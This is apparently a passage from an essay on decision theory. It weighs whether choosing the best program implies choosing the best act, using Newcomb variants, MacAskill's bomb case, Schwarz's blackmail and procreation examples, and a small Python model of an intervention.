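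A variant of Newcomb's problem gives a mild reason to doubt premise 3. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put a million dollars in one only if it foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the other even after seeing the million. A program that does this gets $1,000,000, while a program that always takes both boxes gets $1,000. But an agent that sees the million and follows the best program passes up $1,000 it could take. Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that causal decision theorists tend to end up poor here, and so do evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by how good the news of it would be.

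### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a higher-stakes case. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Left holds a live bomb, and anyone who takes Left slowly burns to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent to predict its choice. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion (10^24) predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its choices again.

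A commenter on the essay noticed that the best policy depends on what the simulation sees, which the story doesn't specify. Let D be the cost of burning to death, in dollars.

| Policy | Average cost if the simulation sees an empty Left | Average cost if the simulation sees a bomb in Left |
|---|---|---|
| Left, whatever it sees | D/10^24 | D/10^24 |
| Right, whatever it sees | 100 | 100 |
| Left if it is empty, Right if it holds a bomb | 100/10^24 | Just under 100 |

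Taking Left only when it holds a bomb is never the best policy. If the simulation sees an empty box, the best policy is to avoid the bomb, so an agent that sees a bomb pays the $100, and nobody objects to that.

If the simulation sees a bomb, the best policy is to take Left regardless, unless D is more than about 10^26 dollars. For an agent that values its life at $10 million, this policy costs far less than a trillionth of a cent on average. Premise 3 then implies that an agent looking at the bomb should take Left.

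MacAskill objects that an agent certain of its circumstances and of every act's payoff should take the act with the highest payoff. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs. Here the agent would lose $100 by taking Right and die by taking Left. Its death can't deter anyone or earn it a reputation. Left does better on average across a trillion trillion cases, but the agent knows it is in the one where Left kills it.

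The best program would take Right if burning to death were worse than losing any amount of money. But an agent with that ranking would have to give up any amount of money to avoid the slightest risk of burning to death, and MacAskill could restate the case with a milder injury.

The commenter also argued that if the simulation sees a bomb, an agent that sees one can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. A selfish agent may then reason that its choice doesn't matter if it is the simulation and that Left is fatal if it isn't, so it should take Right. W can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns a utility to the whole history of the world without marking anyone in it as "me". Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes. The first agreed, but thought that someone who hadn't made that commitment could still rationally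 take Right.

### Why one-boxers end up rich

The usual argument for premise 3 is that the agents who follow it do better. One-boxers have taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper (1978) answered in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, writing that two-boxers never had a choice about the million because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

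Lewis then concluded that one-boxers don't have to accept this answer. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on he will leave the million only for people who choose irrationally by the one-boxers' own standard. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is there if it takes one box, and q the probability if it takes both. By the one-boxers' standard, taking one box is irrational if p is less than q + 0.001.

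- If taking one box is irrational, the predictor rewards it. Then p is about 1 and q about 0, which makes it rational.
- If taking both boxes is irrational, the predictor rewards that. Then q is about 1 and p about 0, which makes it rational.
- If the choices tie, neither is irrational and he never leaves the million. Then p and q are both about 0, but a tie requires p to be higher by 0.001.

Nobody can reliably reward what one-boxers call irrational unless the reward surprises them, because announcing it in advance is always self-contradictory. Lewis called the result a standoff, since each side can consistently keep its own view of what winning the million proves.

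The same reasoning applies to W. If a world rewards some output enough, the programs that return it become the best. So one can consistently measure rationality by W, but that is no argument against someone who measures it differently. In *Riches and Rationality*, for example, Gallow has a fictional two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, which may differ from the wealth they end up with.

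### From a good disposition to a good act

David Gauthier defended the step from disposition to act in his book *Morals by Agreement*. MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*. People disposed to act morally towards others with the same disposition get more out of their dealings with them than people who always maximize their own utility. So it is rational to acquire the disposition and, once someone has it, to act on it. According to Greene, Gauthier called a disposition rational if its holder can expect at least as much utility from his choices as he would with any other disposition. This is nearly the definition of x*, with "disposition" in place of "program".

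Gauthier held that agents should accept a theory that tells them to keep mutually beneficial agreements even when they would gain by breaking them. Darwall (2022) points out that Gauthier also held that this theory is correct, not only that it is rational to be disposed to believe it.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects the step from a rational disposition to a rational act. He notes that Gauthier doesn't claim that morality and self-interest always coincide, and that Gauthier even concedes that an agent may know the moral act is worse for it. Parfit holds that an act can be irrational even though it was rational to acquire the disposition behind it, just as a belief can be useful but false.

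*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a forum post about this dispute, imagines a demon who scans people's brains and tortures everyone above a minimal standard of rationality. People would be better off falling below the standard. If premise 3 were true without restriction, the foolish things they then did would be rational.

A defender of premise 3 can exclude the demon case, because the demon responds to how people think, which makes that world code-dependent. This reply doesn't work for the bomb case, which is output-dependent because the predictor responds only to what the agent would choose.

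Gauthier later added a condition that does handle the bomb case. As MacIntosh (2022) reports it, acting on an intention is never rational if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. Suppose a driver will rescue a woman stranded in the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once they reach the city. The condition allows her to pay, because paying leaves her alive and $1,000 poorer, and she would be dead if she had never intended to pay. It forbids the agent that sees the bomb from taking Left, because acting on that intention would burn the agent to death, whereas without the intention it would have lost only $100.

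That is a sensible compromise, but it gives up premise 3 as stated. If the predictor simulates an agent that follows Gauthier's condition seeing a bomb, the simulated agent takes Right. The predictor therefore predicts Right, and the real agent almost always loses $100, whereas the best program almost always loses nothing.

### Blackmail and procreation

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a more ordinary case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in a similar situation again. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this advice insane, since you are already being blackmailed. He adds that neither side can prove its judgement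 from neutral premises.

A commenter replied that functional decision theory does pay if the demand is small enough compared with the blackmailer's chance of error. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1 and ruin would cost $100,000. He targets everyone who would pay and a fraction e of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1 and a policy of refusing costs $100,000e on average, so refusing is better only if e is below 1 in 100,000. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on the error rate, but his objection still applies when the blackmailer is accurate enough.

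Schwarz also disputes premise 2. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do better, and those who refuse come out ahead only if we also count how rarely they face him. An engineer who wanted to build an agent with the highest lifetime utility would count this, but Schwarz doubts that average success across a population is the right test of a decision theory. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however the agents got into them, and by that test selfish causal agents usually do better.

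In another of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he might well not exist. Suppose he values a happy life at 10, a miserable one at 2 and not existing at 0, and let r be the probability that his father followed the theory. If his father would have had children when not following it, then under the theory not having children is worth 10(1 − r) and having them is worth 2, so the man should have children if r is above 0.8. A world function would give the same result if x also replaced the father's decision.

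Commenters objected that the father had no such reason to have children unless his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that the man only needs some reason to believe his father was in the same position. The example is less clear-cut than the bomb, because its verdict depends on what we assume about the father. But the man certainly exists, and he makes himself miserable because of a possibility he knows is false.

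Schwarz would rather get the benefits of good dispositions by changing what agents care about. If both players in the twin prisoner's dilemma care equally about both payoffs, each wants the highest total. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating gives a total of 20 instead of 0 if the twin cooperates, and 0 instead of −10 if the twin defects, so even a causal agent cooperates. Similarly, a proud person who would rather be ruined than give in has no reason to pay a blackmailer. This approach doesn't need premise 3, but it works only where a suitable preference exists. Schwarz accepts that his caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the problem hardly ever arises in a world like ours.

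### What defenders say about the bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares, whom *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* quotes at length, argue for functional decision theory on the basis of the utility that agents achieve. They say it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows the theory, because its followers get more of what they want. They also argue that it would be strange to have to hide textbooks on the "correct" theory from loved ones.

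MacAskill replies that the best theory for a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. He also distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for making decisions. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a good player relies on rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill suggests using causal decision theory to judge acts and dispositions separately. It can then be best to be someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though each act of cooperation is a mistake. On this view, much of premise 2 is true but premise 3 is false.

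In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski defines success for updateless decision theory as the highest expected utility according to the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. MacAskill had objected that this would make people ignore what they learn. On his account, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus, would still have to choose avocado. Demski answers that a policy can depend on the tasting, and that "choose whichever you turn out to like" has higher expected utility under the original probabilities than "choose avocado".

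Demski also thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. The bomb story does this by giving the predictor's error rate, so he considers it fair to include the cases where no bomb appears. That makes premise 2 precise, but someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will still ask why those cases matter after the agent has seen the bomb.

Other defenders deny that the agent gives up a guaranteed payoff at all. They divide the problem into two cases:

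- The predictor is wrong about the agent. Everyone agrees that it should then take Right.
- The predictor is right about the agent. An agent that takes Left then never sees a bomb, so "see the bomb and take Left" describes something impossible. The real comparison is between losing $100 and losing nothing.

The conclusion depends on how much weight each case gets. Left is better under the original probabilities, because the predictor is almost certainly right. But if the agent sees the bomb and takes Left, the predictor was certainly wrong. Defenders answer that the agent has no control over the predictor's accuracy and so shouldn't treat the predictor's error as settled. This makes taking Left easier to understand, but it doesn't refute Guaranteed Payoffs, which already treats the bomb as settled.

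### Commitment instead of choice

Another proposal is to drop premise 3 and keep the rest of the argument. On this view, functional and updateless decision theory are theories of which commitments to make, and other theories cover which acts are rational. Demski and Garrabrant similarly describe updateless decision theory as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to.

On this proposal, people should make a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The rescued traveller then pays the driver because she has committed to doing so, much as people keep promises that have turned out badly. The agent that sees the bomb may take Left for the same reason, and the proposal does not require its act to be rational.

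This makes the advice easier to accept, but it doesn't give everyone the same advice. An agent that never made the commitment has no reason to take Left, but premise 3 still applies to it. A commitment made after the prediction also comes too late to influence it, as in the virus problem, where the researcher has already stolen the agent's code. And a person who can reconsider may ask why she should keep her commitment when she is facing the bomb.

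A program may have no step at which it reconsiders. A designer who installs a program that returns the best program's output is choosing a program, so she can rely on premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 matters to an agent that can examine its own decision rule and depart from it.

### An intervention while the world runs

According to one diagnosis, the two camps don't disagree about rationality at all, because each is right about a different world. Program choice allows only one choice, the choice of x, before the world runs. On this reading, causal decision theory also allows the agent to step in later and change the act without the predictor having foreseen it. As a program:

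```
def W(x):
    box1 = 1000
    prediction = out(x)
    box2 = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = out(x)
    choice = intervention()    # overrides the program's output
    return box2 + (box1 if choice == 2 else 0)
```

| Program x | Intervention returns 1 | Intervention returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "return 1" | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| "return 2" | 0 | 1,000 |

A cosmic ray could be such an intervention. The agent runs a program that takes one box, the predictor fills the opaque box, and then a ray flips a bit and the agent takes both. It gets 1,001,000. If an agent could control intervention(), both camps would agree that intervention() should return 2, and under program choice x should also be "return 1".

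Causal decision theorists would probably deny that this describes the world they think they live in. An agent that expected to take both boxes after being predicted to take one would expect to get 1,001,000. Lewis expected to get 1,000, and stressed that two-boxers aren't surprised to find the million missing. *On Functional Decision Theory* also denies that causal decision theory imagines an agent acting against its own decision function. On its account, when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we imagine that your decision function tells you to take one box.

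The added line does resemble how causal decision theorists evaluate acts. Gibbard and Harper say that a person facing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. In their theory, what the predictor has already done stays the same when she imagines a different act. As *Two-boxing is irrational* observes, they therefore deny that the predictor would have foreseen her act if she had acted differently, even if his predictions are in fact always correct. The paper questions whether ordinary English conditionals work this way, but accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that theirs do. They can ask what would happen if the prediction failed without believing that it ever will.

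If both camps read the original world program, with no intervention in it, they would agree on what every program earns but still disagree about whether to take the second box. The diagnosis holds only if facts about what *would* happen count as facts about the world. Some defenders of functional decision theory think they do, and say that causal decision theory gets those facts wrong.

Greene explains the disagreement without giving the agent any extra power. He compares decision theorists to pharmacists, who vary a treatment and hold everything else fixed. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, taking both boxes does better. If we vary the decision theory and let the predictor respond to it, the theory that recommends taking one box does better. Both are causal results, and both camps can accept them. Greene favours testing theories, which amounts to accepting premise 3.

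The two experiments can also disagree in a world without a predictor. In the discussion below his essay, Schwarz imagines three pilots who decide by majority vote whether to fly on or divert. They all reason from the same data, and there is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that something is wrong and that diverting is safer. Under causal decision theory, it therefore seems that each pilot should vote to divert, and all three divert a sound plane. A program that votes to fly on gets them to their destination. Schwarz, who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, thinks that, intuitively, the pilots should vote to fly on, and he calls the case perplexing.
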